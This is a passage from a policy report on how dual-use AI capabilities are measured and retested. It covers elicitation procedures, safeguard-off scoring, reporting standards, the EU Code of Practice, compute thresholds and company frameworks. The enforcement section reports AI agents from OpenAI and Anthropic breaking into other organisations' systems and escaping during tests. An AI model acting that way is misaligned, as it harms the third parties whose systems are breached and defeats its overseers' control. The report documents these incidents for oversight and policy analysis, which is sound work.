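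It is unclear how far the document applies to deployers. Its definition includes incidents that occur while an agent is in use, but its practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and "may also apply to deployers". A deployer could follow several of them without much difficulty, such as limiting an agent's access and keeping logs, but would depend on the developer for anything that requires changing the model. The larger problem may be getting deployers to read the document at all, because its full title ends with "in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation" and a retailer that connects an agent to its payment system is not training or evaluating a model.

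## New guidance on measuring capability

Since 2024, government bodies and researchers have written several documents on measuring what general-purpose models can do. None of the main ones is a formal standard, which is a document that has passed through the procedures of a standards body. Some are guidance, which is finished advice published by an agency or group, and others are drafts, which may still change.

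The earliest guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and took comments until March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind it, although the draft also cited a statute, the National AI Initiative Act. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) web page still showed the second draft in March 2026, so it is safest to treat the text as unfinished.

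NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software or another model grades the answers. Comments on the first draft were due by 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a working method that the British institute adopted for its own staff. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the only finished international text. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, completed it in July 2026 and still cited the draft of NIST AI 800-2.

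The table shows how far each text covers the three dependencies. "Covered" means that the text gives evaluators something specific to do. "Partly" means that it mentions the dependency without giving a method, or addresses only part of it.

| Document | Status | User inputs | Scale and setting | Enhancement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) | Second draft, January 2025 | Covered | Partly: number of users and their level of access | Partly: scaffolds and fine-tuning in tests, and a margin of no stated size for later gains |
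| Benchmark practices (NIST AI 800-2) | First draft, January 2026 | Covered | Partly: budgets for each test | Partly: scaffolds |
| AISI's protocol | One institute's working method | Covered | Partly: attackers' computing resources | Partly: tools and scaffolds that testers already know |
| The network's document | Finished guidance, July 2026 | Covered | Partly: reasoning effort and number of attempts | Mostly out of scope |

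It is too early to score NIST's draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, in the same way. The draft covers how much a model helps people, which is closest to user inputs. Comments are open until February 2027, so a final version is unlikely before spring 2027.

### The misuse guidelines

NIST AI 800-1 has the broadest coverage because it starts from the attacker. Before training a model, a developer writes threat profiles that each describe a harmful task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how harm would follow. One profile might describe a small criminal group that uses a coding agent to break into company servers and demand ransoms. The developer then estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, given how many such groups exist and what they can already do with other tools.

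When testing, the developer should get the best performance it can by adjusting prompts, building scaffolds and fine-tuning the model. If an attacker could put in more effort or resources than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. Red teams that test the safeguards can get extra access to the model, or an easier version of the task, to make up for this difference. An appendix on chemical and biological weapons suggests describing attackers by their scientific experience, time, access to materials and skill with models, including whether they could fine-tune one on private data. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation decides all of this for itself.

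The draft advises developers to consider in their risk assessments whether a planned release would change how many people can use the model, and with what level of access. But the main text has no method for estimating how the number of users affects expected harm, so a developer whose user base grew tenfold after release would have to work that out for itself.

The draft suggests allowing for later enhancement with a margin of safety, in case the real risk turns out higher than the measured one. The margin can reflect what attackers may learn after release about augmenting the model or getting round its safeguards, and it should be larger for severe or uncertain risks. Suppose a developer considers a 20% success rate on certain attack tasks dangerous. It would add safeguards at 15% with a margin of 5 percentage points, or at 10% with a margin of 10 points. The draft doesn't explain how to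 choose between these margins. Experiments with larger token budgets could help set the margin, at least for cyber tasks.

Two of the draft's recommendations look weaker now than in January 2025. One is to consider using cheap automated tests as an indication that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and to run more expensive tests if the first results are inconclusive or worrying. Given the budget experiments, a low score on a cheap test may look conclusive even though the test stopped too early, and the developer would then see no reason to run the expensive one. The advice to maximise performance reduces this risk only if testers also apply it to the cheap tests.

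The draft directs companies that build on somebody else's model to the whole set of objectives "if necessary", with particular attention to mitigating misuse and monitoring for it. It does not single out measurement for them, yet a company that connects a model to a command line may be the only one able to test the combination before customers use it.

### How to run an elicitation experiment

AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its evaluation scientists spent two months combining different teams' practices into one checklist. Before an experiment, staff choose a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot. They report methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues do not repeat the effort.

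AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in their skill at getting results from a model, their knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford. A tester could use plain prompts to represent a novice, and a scaffold and several copies of the model working together to represent a well-funded group. This produces a range of scores for one model, which is more useful than a single maximum for deciding on safeguards because it shows how much expertise and money an attacker would need.

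The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its document for third-party evaluators, many of whom will be new to the work. It defines elicitation as measuring a capability at the level relevant to the evaluation's purpose, which is not always the highest level possible. The core of the procedure has five steps:

1. Evaluators put two to five test questions in an exploratory set, 70–80% of the questions in a tuning set and 20–30% in an evaluation set. No question belongs to more than one set.
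2. They try the exploratory questions by hand, read the answers and check that scores are roughly in line with published ones. A large discrepancy may mean that the service running the model has degraded it.
3. They adjust prompts, formatting and other settings on the tuning set. They record what they changed, why, and what difference it made, including changes they later drop.
4. They choose the final settings. These include reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and whether the developer's safeguards are on or off. They report the reasoning effort and justify the choice on safeguards.
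5. They run the final version on the evaluation set, with several trials per question, and report the result with a measure of uncertainty.

The network says that failing to keep the final questions separate from those used to choose prompts is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Without that separation, luck can inflate the best-scoring prompt's result. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 75 questions, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%. If their scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would score about 61% on average through luck alone, but only about 50% on new questions. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

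Some failures in the final run are unrelated to the model's capability. METR (2024) earlier proposed a rule for handling them, which the network's document lacks. If a failure is spurious, for example because the test computer crashed, evaluators may fix the fault and rerun the question, or count the attempt as a success. If the failure is real, evaluators should already have tried to prevent it while working on the development questions, and they do not fix it at test time. The rule is sensible, but it gives evaluators some room to choose which failures to excuse, so readers need to see a list of the excused failures.

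### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions about finding and exploiting flaws in software, and wants to know how well a model can do at its best. The evaluator puts 3 questions in the exploratory set, 75 in the tuning set and 22 in the evaluation set. The log of work on the tuning set might look like this:

| Version | Change | Correct, out of 75 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
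| 1 | Standard prompt, medium reasoning effort, safeguards on | 30 (40%) | Use as baseline |
| 2 | Clearer instructions | 34 (45%) | Keep |
| 3 | High reasoning effort | 41 (55%) | Keep |
| 4 | Long list of hints | 39 (52%) | Drop |
| 5 | Safeguards off | 45 (60%) | Keep |

The evaluator then runs the final version once on the 22 unseen questions, and the model gets 12 right, or 55%. The evaluator should report this figure, because the 60% includes some luck from choosing among versions. The log also shows that reasoning effort added more to the score than any other change.

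A score from 22 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be from 34% to 75%. If the developer adds safeguards at 50%, this result is too imprecise to show whether they are needed. Using all 100 questions for the final score would have cut the margin to about 10 points but left the evaluator none for tuning.

A larger benchmark would remove most of this conflict. With 1,000 questions, the evaluator could still use 75 for tuning and keep more than 900 for the final score, which would have a margin of about 3 points. In a footnote, the network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and explains that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. A contract or formal standard that included "70–80%" without the footnote would force evaluators with large benchmarks to waste most of their questions.

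With safeguards switched back on, the same prompt might get only 7 of the 22 questions right, or 32%. The 55% score estimates what the model can do, and the 32% score estimates what a user gets without trying to defeat the safeguards. The network's procedure requires evaluators to state and justify which setting they chose, but it doesn't require them to publish both scores. Both scores are useful for a dual-use model, because the 55% score is closer to what someone who stole the weights could obtain.

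NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), already in final form, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Running each of the 22 questions ten times would give a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy but would help much less with generalized accuracy, because the evaluator would still have seen only 22 questions. Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure for misuse, because an attacker's targets will not be in the benchmark.

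The report also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions. A benchmark of past exercises may also not be a fair sample of the systems that criminals attack, and no statistical method can correct for questions missing from the benchmark.

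### Fixed prompts and adapted prompts

Elicitation adapts the prompt to each model, while a fair comparison seems to require the same prompt for every model. The two approaches can produce different rankings. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B scores 40% with a standard prompt, but A scores 55% and B scores 65% with prompts tuned to each model. A company that will use the standard prompt in its product should prefer A, but a government deciding which model needs stronger safeguards should worry more about B.

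The network deals with this by separating the scoring of answers from their generation. Evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and graders, but whether they should also generate them in the same way depends on the question. Evaluators comparing prompts hold the other settings constant, while those measuring what a model can do use conditions that suit it, since poor results from an unsuitable prompt reveal little about the model's ability.

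Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's principles for designing a test as comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimisation, which is the draft's term for elicitation. Two evaluators could follow the draft but weight these principles differently, and so publish different scores for the same model. That is acceptable if each states the purpose of the test, but a certificate that reported only the score would not show the difference in weighting.

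Adapting prompts to each model also lets evaluators favour one over another. An evaluator who spends 40 hours tuning prompts for one company's model and 2 hours on its rival's can make the first look more capable, or the second look safer. Evaluators could instead allow the same number of staff hours, prompt versions and tokens for each model. Equal effort is not perfectly fair, because some models are harder to prompt well, but readers can check it, and the prompts can still differ between models.

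Large testing programmes tend to prioritise comparability. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme applies the same criteria to every model and starts with models that process both images and text. Identical conditions are a good basis for ranking products that companies want to buy. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators would need to add an adapted test, much as AISI did when it re-estimated its cyber trend at larger token budgets.

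### What the network's document excludes

The network's document covers automated tests of models with ready-made questions. It excludes the interpretation of results, the design of new tests and several other kinds of evaluation. Four of the exclusions matter most for dual-use models:

- Agents that use tools and work on long tasks are out of scope, although many of the practices also apply to them. The best evidence that extra computing increases dangerous capability comes from agents, and the document itself describes larger token budgets as more relevant to them.
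- Evaluators get no advice on testing safeguards. In the worked example, they could report that safeguards lowered the score from 55% to 32% without finding out whether a simple rewording would restore it.
- Uplift studies are excluded, so nothing in the procedure shows whether a novice could act on the model's answers.
- Without advice on interpretation, two evaluators could obtain the same 55%, with the same wide margin, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model needs safeguards.

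The network presents automated tests as one layer of evaluation and refers readers to other guides for the rest, including NIST AI 800-2 for agents and a RAND paper for uplift. Starting with the simplest kind of test is reasonable for a first document, but new evaluators may do only the part it gives instructions for. A buyer might then accept a report as evidence about a coding agent when the evaluator followed the network's advice exactly but tested only the model inside the agent.

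AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that, after meetings in late 2025, the network's members agreed that evaluators should test AI systems as well as models, but had not settled how. By July, Singapore's institute had published advice on this, covering realistic test environments and ways to measure how a system reached its result as well as whether it succeeded. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

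NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, August 2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments around their goals and the effects they want to measure. This could help a hospital or bank that has added tools to a model, if no public benchmark represents the combination. But an organisation that chooses its own goals may not test a dual-use model for dangerous capabilities.

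The guidance is least developed on enhancements that appear after a model's release. A tester who follows any of these documents can include the tools and scaffolds available at the time of the test, but needs another way to learn about later ones. A separate report, NIST AI 800-4, collects current practices and open problems in monitoring deployed systems. It is useful preparation for guidance on these enhancements, but it does not specify when a developer should repeat a test.

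### Reliability

The Princeton comment on NIST AI 800-2 objects that the draft focuses on how often a model succeeds and pays too little attention to how reliably it behaves. It draws on a study in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They divide reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a model can predict when it is likely to fail) and safety (how serious its failures are). They found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

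They want NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle and to require several runs of each task. NIST's draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran each task five times themselves. They also found that agents that handled technical faults well, such as a connection timing out, could still fail when someone rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. This is a strong reason not to rely on a single wording when eliciting a model's capabilities.

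Repeated runs also matter for misuse, because a less consistent model can be more dangerous when an attacker can try again. Suppose model A always succeeds against 70 of 100 servers and never against the other 30, while model B has a 70% chance against each server on every attempt. Both are expected to score 70% in a single run. After five independent attempts on each server, A will still have broken into 70, while B will have broken into 99.8 on average.

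An attacker who can retry freely can use a model that succeeds only occasionally, but if the first failed attempt alerts a security team, consistency becomes valuable. A standard that combined capability and reliability into one score would obscure this difference. It would be better to require the results of each run for each task, so that readers could assess both cases.

Researchers at Princeton University also warn that errors in a benchmark distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. In a customer-service benchmark, incorrect answer keys made agents that had solved the task look overconfident. After the researchers removed the faulty questions, almost all the agents scored better on predictability. Extra runs cannot correct such errors, because a wrong answer key produces the wrong mark every time.

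### Reporting standards

Even a well-designed test is hard to judge if the report omits how the evaluator ran it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a list of what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM is the researchers' proposal and has not passed through a standards body, although they call it a standard.

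The list has six parts: the threat the test concerns, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and how the results are interpreted. Under elicitation, a developer gives the exact model version, states which safeguards were active and describes its techniques in adequate detail. Under performance, it reports uncertainty, the number of runs and results under alternative conditions. In the worked example, the evaluator would meet much of this by publishing the log, the 22-question result and the score with safeguards on.

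Several items go further than the network's advice. The developer says in advance, if it can, which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. It also states what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, predicts how performance may soon change, and discloses how much time staff had to interpret the results before release. The prediction is the only item that covers later improvement. It could reveal that a developer tested a model when it expected the score to rise soon, although the prediction doesn't have to be accurate.

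McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such detail matters. OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but the score can't be compared directly with scores from the original benchmark, so the developer has to explain what it changed.

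Disclosure can be dangerous if it shows people how to elicit a harmful capability. STREAM proposes that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. The public then has to trust the independent body, but that is better than trusting only the company that wants to release the model. In July, Canada's institute similarly argued for as much transparency as possible while withholding sensitive test data and methods of defeating safeguards.

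STREAM measures the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it does not measure the quality of the test. A developer could test a model with 20 easy questions and a poor prompt, disclose everything and receive a high mark. The disclosure would at least let experts see that the test was weak. They often cannot tell now, since most of the sources McFadyen and colleagues checked did not report even a token limit. McCaslin and colleagues also mention Audit Cards, a separate proposal under which evaluators would report the computing resources and data they had and any independent review.

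### Whether it is too early for formal standards

Many writers of this guidance doubt that the science is ready for anything firmer. AISI considers the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. NIST notes that some published benchmark results omit error bars and other basic expressions of uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues' findings on risk analysis also support this doubt.

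A formal standard based on weak science could do harm, because standards bodies are slow to revise their texts. If a committee had decided in 2024 that a modest token budget was sufficient for testing, when larger ones seemed to add little, developers might still be passing that test today with models that can do much more than it shows. A certificate can also discourage further checks, since customers and insurers may assume that the model has already been tested adequately.

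Those who want to move faster point to the risks of waiting. Coefficient Giving, a funder of evaluation research, quotes the International AI Safety Report 2025, which called the lack of clear standards an urgent policy challenge because "AI models are being deployed faster than their risks can be evaluated". The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) observes that benchmark results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address evaluation for certification. An insurer that will rely on a test anyway is better off with imperfect guidance than with none.

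The usual compromise is guidance that can be updated quickly. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it, and the NIST AI 800-2 draft anticipates updates as the field advances. NIST's pilot project on "zero drafts" offers a route from such guidance to formal standards. NIST prepares early texts, including one on testing, for standards bodies to develop, and asks the public which subjects are mature enough.

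Some subjects are probably ready for a formal standard. The network's members agree that evaluators should state their purpose, describe their methods, estimate uncertainty and check the quality of their results. A standard could require all of this now, along with separate questions for tuning and a record of settings, because none of it depends on knowing how much elicitation is enough. The agreement is somewhat less independent than a list of ten members suggests, since the American centre says in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the consensus reflects many of its own efforts, including NIST AI 800-2. Still, these are ordinary rules of experimental science, and new evidence seems unlikely to overturn them.

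Updatable guidance is a better place for pass marks, token budgets and the size of safety buffers, because sensible figures can change within months and vary between fields. This depends on someone updating the guidance, and the public record of NIST AI 800-1 is discouraging, since the second draft predates nearly all the experiments with large token budgets. A contract or law that relies on such guidance also has to say which version applies. If it names one, the requirements may go out of date, and if it refers to the latest version, the agency that revises the text can change a company's obligations without a vote or a new law.

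## Rules and company policies on when to test again

The guidance on measuring capability gives little detail on who has to repeat a test, or when. An EU code for developers of the most advanced models covers this most fully so far. American law and the companies' own policies cover less.

### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models as having systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. The Commission calls the Code voluntary. A developer that does not sign it must comply with the Act another way, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

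The Code's glossary addresses the confusion over what "the model" means by explaining that one model may have many versions, with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards. In a risk assessment, "the model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer that tested only its chat app would not have tested the model in this sense.

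An appendix to the Code lists affordances and other sources of risk that developers must consider. They include access to tools and computing power, the ability to run many copies, the release strategy, the degree of human oversight, the number of business users and end users, and the number and ability of likely attackers. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, called the Code's lists of capabilities, propensities and affordances "pretty state-of-the-art" in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

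The duties on elicitation are also more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Developers have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as adapting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning the model and adjusting prompts. They must at least match two things:

- the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios;
- the way people are expected to use the model, judging by the products the developer is planning and by those that already use similar models, if the developer knows of them.

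The second duty would cover a tool built for a competitor's model. Test teams also need enough time and computing power, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

New assessments can begin in several ways.

| Occasion | What the developer does | When |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger point the developer has chosen, such as a date or a change in users, tools or computing | Lighter tests, which need not meet the full testing requirements | As its own framework provides |
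| A deliberate change that seriously weakens the case for the model's safety | Full assessment and updated report | Before releasing the change |
| Another event that weakens the case, such as an incident, a new kind of use or a better testing method | Full assessment and updated report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" after noticing |
| The model is still among the developer's most capable | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |

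Developers also have to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case for a model's safety. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe to release because it breaks into fewer than 10% of test servers. One such condition could be the release of a public scaffold that raises the rate above 10%. If someone published one, the developer would have to reassess the model even though its weights had not changed.

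### Whether the Code closes the gap

The Code covers prompts, scale and later enhancement, so the broad claim that no existing text deals with them is false. It also treats added tools and computing as possible reasons for a new assessment. The Code does not contradict the narrower claim about older technical standards, because it is not a technical standard and was written after the problem had become obvious.

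In March 2026, AISI reported that token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual raised recent models' scores on cyber tasks. The Code counts a material improvement in evaluation methods as a possible reason for reassessment, so a signatory that had tested its model with a small budget should arguably have tested it again that spring. ISO/IEC 42001 contains nothing that would have led to a retest as directly.

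The word "arguably" is needed because most of the triggers depend on whether a change is "material", which the Code does not define. The Code also sets no size for the safety margin that developers must add to their risk thresholds. The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for later improvements, poor elicitation and failing safeguards, so margins of 2 and 20 percentage points could both qualify.

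The Code describes the people who might steal model weights more precisely than the people who might misuse a model. It describes the potential thieves as a group of outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. For elicitation, it requires developers to match "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" but lets them decide who those actors are. Tests by different companies would have been easier to compare if the Code had also specified the misusers' budget and skill level.

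A developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, but it may need a new test to find out whether outsiders' scaffolds have changed what the model can do. An older model also leaves the six-month schedule once its developer has released better ones. It is then subject only to the event triggers, although customers may continue to use it and build tools for it.

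Lighter tests between full assessments save money, and a developer that finds something worrying is supposed to investigate further. But like the cheap first tests in NIST's misuse guidelines, these lighter tests could miss a change that only a larger token budget would reveal.

Public evidence of how well companies apply the elicitation duties is limited. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with the Code's requirements. It found good practices, including setting flexible token limits in cyber tests and allowing five attempts in weapons tests. Such a comparison can only cover what companies publish, and signatories give fuller reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

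### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027, for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). An older model that gains abilities through new tools could therefore escape enforcement until then.

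The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who led the drafting of the Code had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, in a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also wanted a unit to follow developments at the frontier, because nobody had that job at the time. Without one, the AI Office may be slow to notice a new scaffold that should trigger a reassessment.

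The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

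In the first hard case, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). In its requests to developers, the Commission asks about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

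Lawyers disagree with the Commission about how far its powers go. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts raised the same issue after Google disclosed a similar incident. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, so signatories may have promised more than the Act requires. If the exemption applies, the Commission could have difficulty enforcing those extra commitments, which would leave a gap where agents have powerful tools and few safeguards.

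### The harmonised standards

The European standards bodies are writing a separate set of standards to support the AI Act. One of them, prEN 18286 on quality management, completed its public enquiry in January 2026. Nannini and colleagues listed six others that were still working drafts early that year. Four cover risk management, cybersecurity, data quality and bias, and the other two are parts of a framework for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote.

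These standards will not give developers of general-purpose models a method for retesting, even if they arrive on time, because they are for high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately. When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the model's developer has to follow the rules for general-purpose models, and the agent's builder has to follow the rules for systems, which are strict only if the use is high-risk.

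The European Commission's *AI Act*, its official guide to the law, lists high-risk uses such as safety components in transport, exam scoring, sorting job applications and credit scoring, but not general coding agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, a general coding agent is mainly subject to transparency duties, plus product-security rules if its code goes into certain products. Its builder could connect a powerful model to a command line without having to test whether the combination can break into a server.

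The EU's strictest duties on AI systems depend on the declared use, but a dual-use model can be dangerous even when its declared use looks harmless.

### The one-third rule

Someone who modifies a model can also become its provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for it. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot find out that figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

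Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that would be less than 3 × 10²³ operations.

| Modification | Operations | Share of original training | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, prompt or command line | 0 | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning to use tools, at Toolformer's relative cost | 3 × 10²² | 0.1% | No |
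| Expensive fine-tuning | 3 × 10²³ | 1% | No |
| Thirty rounds of expensive fine-tuning | 9 × 10²⁴ | 30% | No |
| Retraining on a large new collection of text | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

The Toolformer example falls below the threshold by a factor of more than 300. Yet on some tasks, its fine-tuning and tools together improved performance more than a twentyfold increase in training computing would have. The rule measures how much computing a modifier used, which for enhancements is a poor guide to how much the model's abilities changed. It can also overstate the change, since the retrained model in the last row might only have become better at Portuguese.

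The rule still makes sense because a company can calculate how much computing it will use before it starts, so it knows whether it will be responsible. A rule based on the change in dangerous capabilities would be better targeted, but every company that fine-tuned a model for customer service would then need to test it for weapons and cyber capabilities to find out whether the rule applied. The one-third rule avoids this testing by leaving responsibility for almost all enhancements with the original developer.

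### California's law and the 10²⁶ threshold

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses training compute to decide which models it covers. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations used for fine-tuning or other material modifications by the developer. Developers of these models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must cover risks from models they use only internally. They can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

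The law requires developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each developer decides which modifications are substantial, but its framework has to explain how it decides. If a customer adds a scaffold to a model, the developer has not released anything, so on a plain reading it does not have to publish a new report.

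The threshold already fails to reliably identify the most capable models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations in the same way, those models are not frontier models under its law, and Anthropic would not have to publish release reports on them. Anthropic would still need a framework if any of its models had exceeded the threshold, and it publishes long reports on its models anyway. A less open company with equally efficient training might publish nothing.

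The EU's lower threshold risks covering too many models. The chairs of the Code expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Many of these would no longer be among the most advanced. The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest their status, or consider thresholds related to capabilities.

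Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ would recreate California's problem. Compute is still useful as a first filter because it is known before a model is tested, and the Commission can correct mistakes by designating models. Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses after training, so a model that can do ten times as much with a larger token budget stays in the same legal category.

### The federal programme

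Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary federal review of models' cyber capabilities. Models that reach the government's classified threshold are "covered frontier models". The government asks their developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The administration finalised its testing framework in August 2026. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the definition of a covered model and the criteria for trusted partners were still not public. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposed using federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers for money, as independent assessors.

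Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, since developers could train their models on published ones. Secrecy about the retesting rule is harder to justify, because the government could publish the token budget it uses, or how often it repeats a test, without revealing any questions. The government gets access to a model before its release, so a scaffold that appears six months later would not obviously give it a reason to retest.

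The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, has deadlines that outsiders can check. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

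A short gap of this kind does little harm, because auditors can use the time to learn how each company works. The content of the minimum standards matters more. If they require a retesting procedure, an auditor can confirm that the company has one. The auditor can also check whether the company missed a required test if the standards specify which events trigger testing.

### What companies have promised

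Companies' frontier safety frameworks are no longer just voluntary policies, because both the EU and California use them. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement. One criterion is how a company accounts for post-training enhancements when it assesses capabilities, because a better scaffold can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same.

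Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the available improvement could come from adopting existing practices. The equivalent score was lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%, which fits the finding that the science is weakest there.

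The scores involve considerable judgement, and Campos, one of the researchers, had co-written the risk management framework that the criteria came from. They also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company could test its models every week and still score badly if its framework did not mention the testing. But a low score does mean that outsiders cannot hold the company to its practice. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions.

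Some early frameworks set numerical thresholds for when to test again. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also planned tests that would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level, with a safety buffer to cover the time between rounds.

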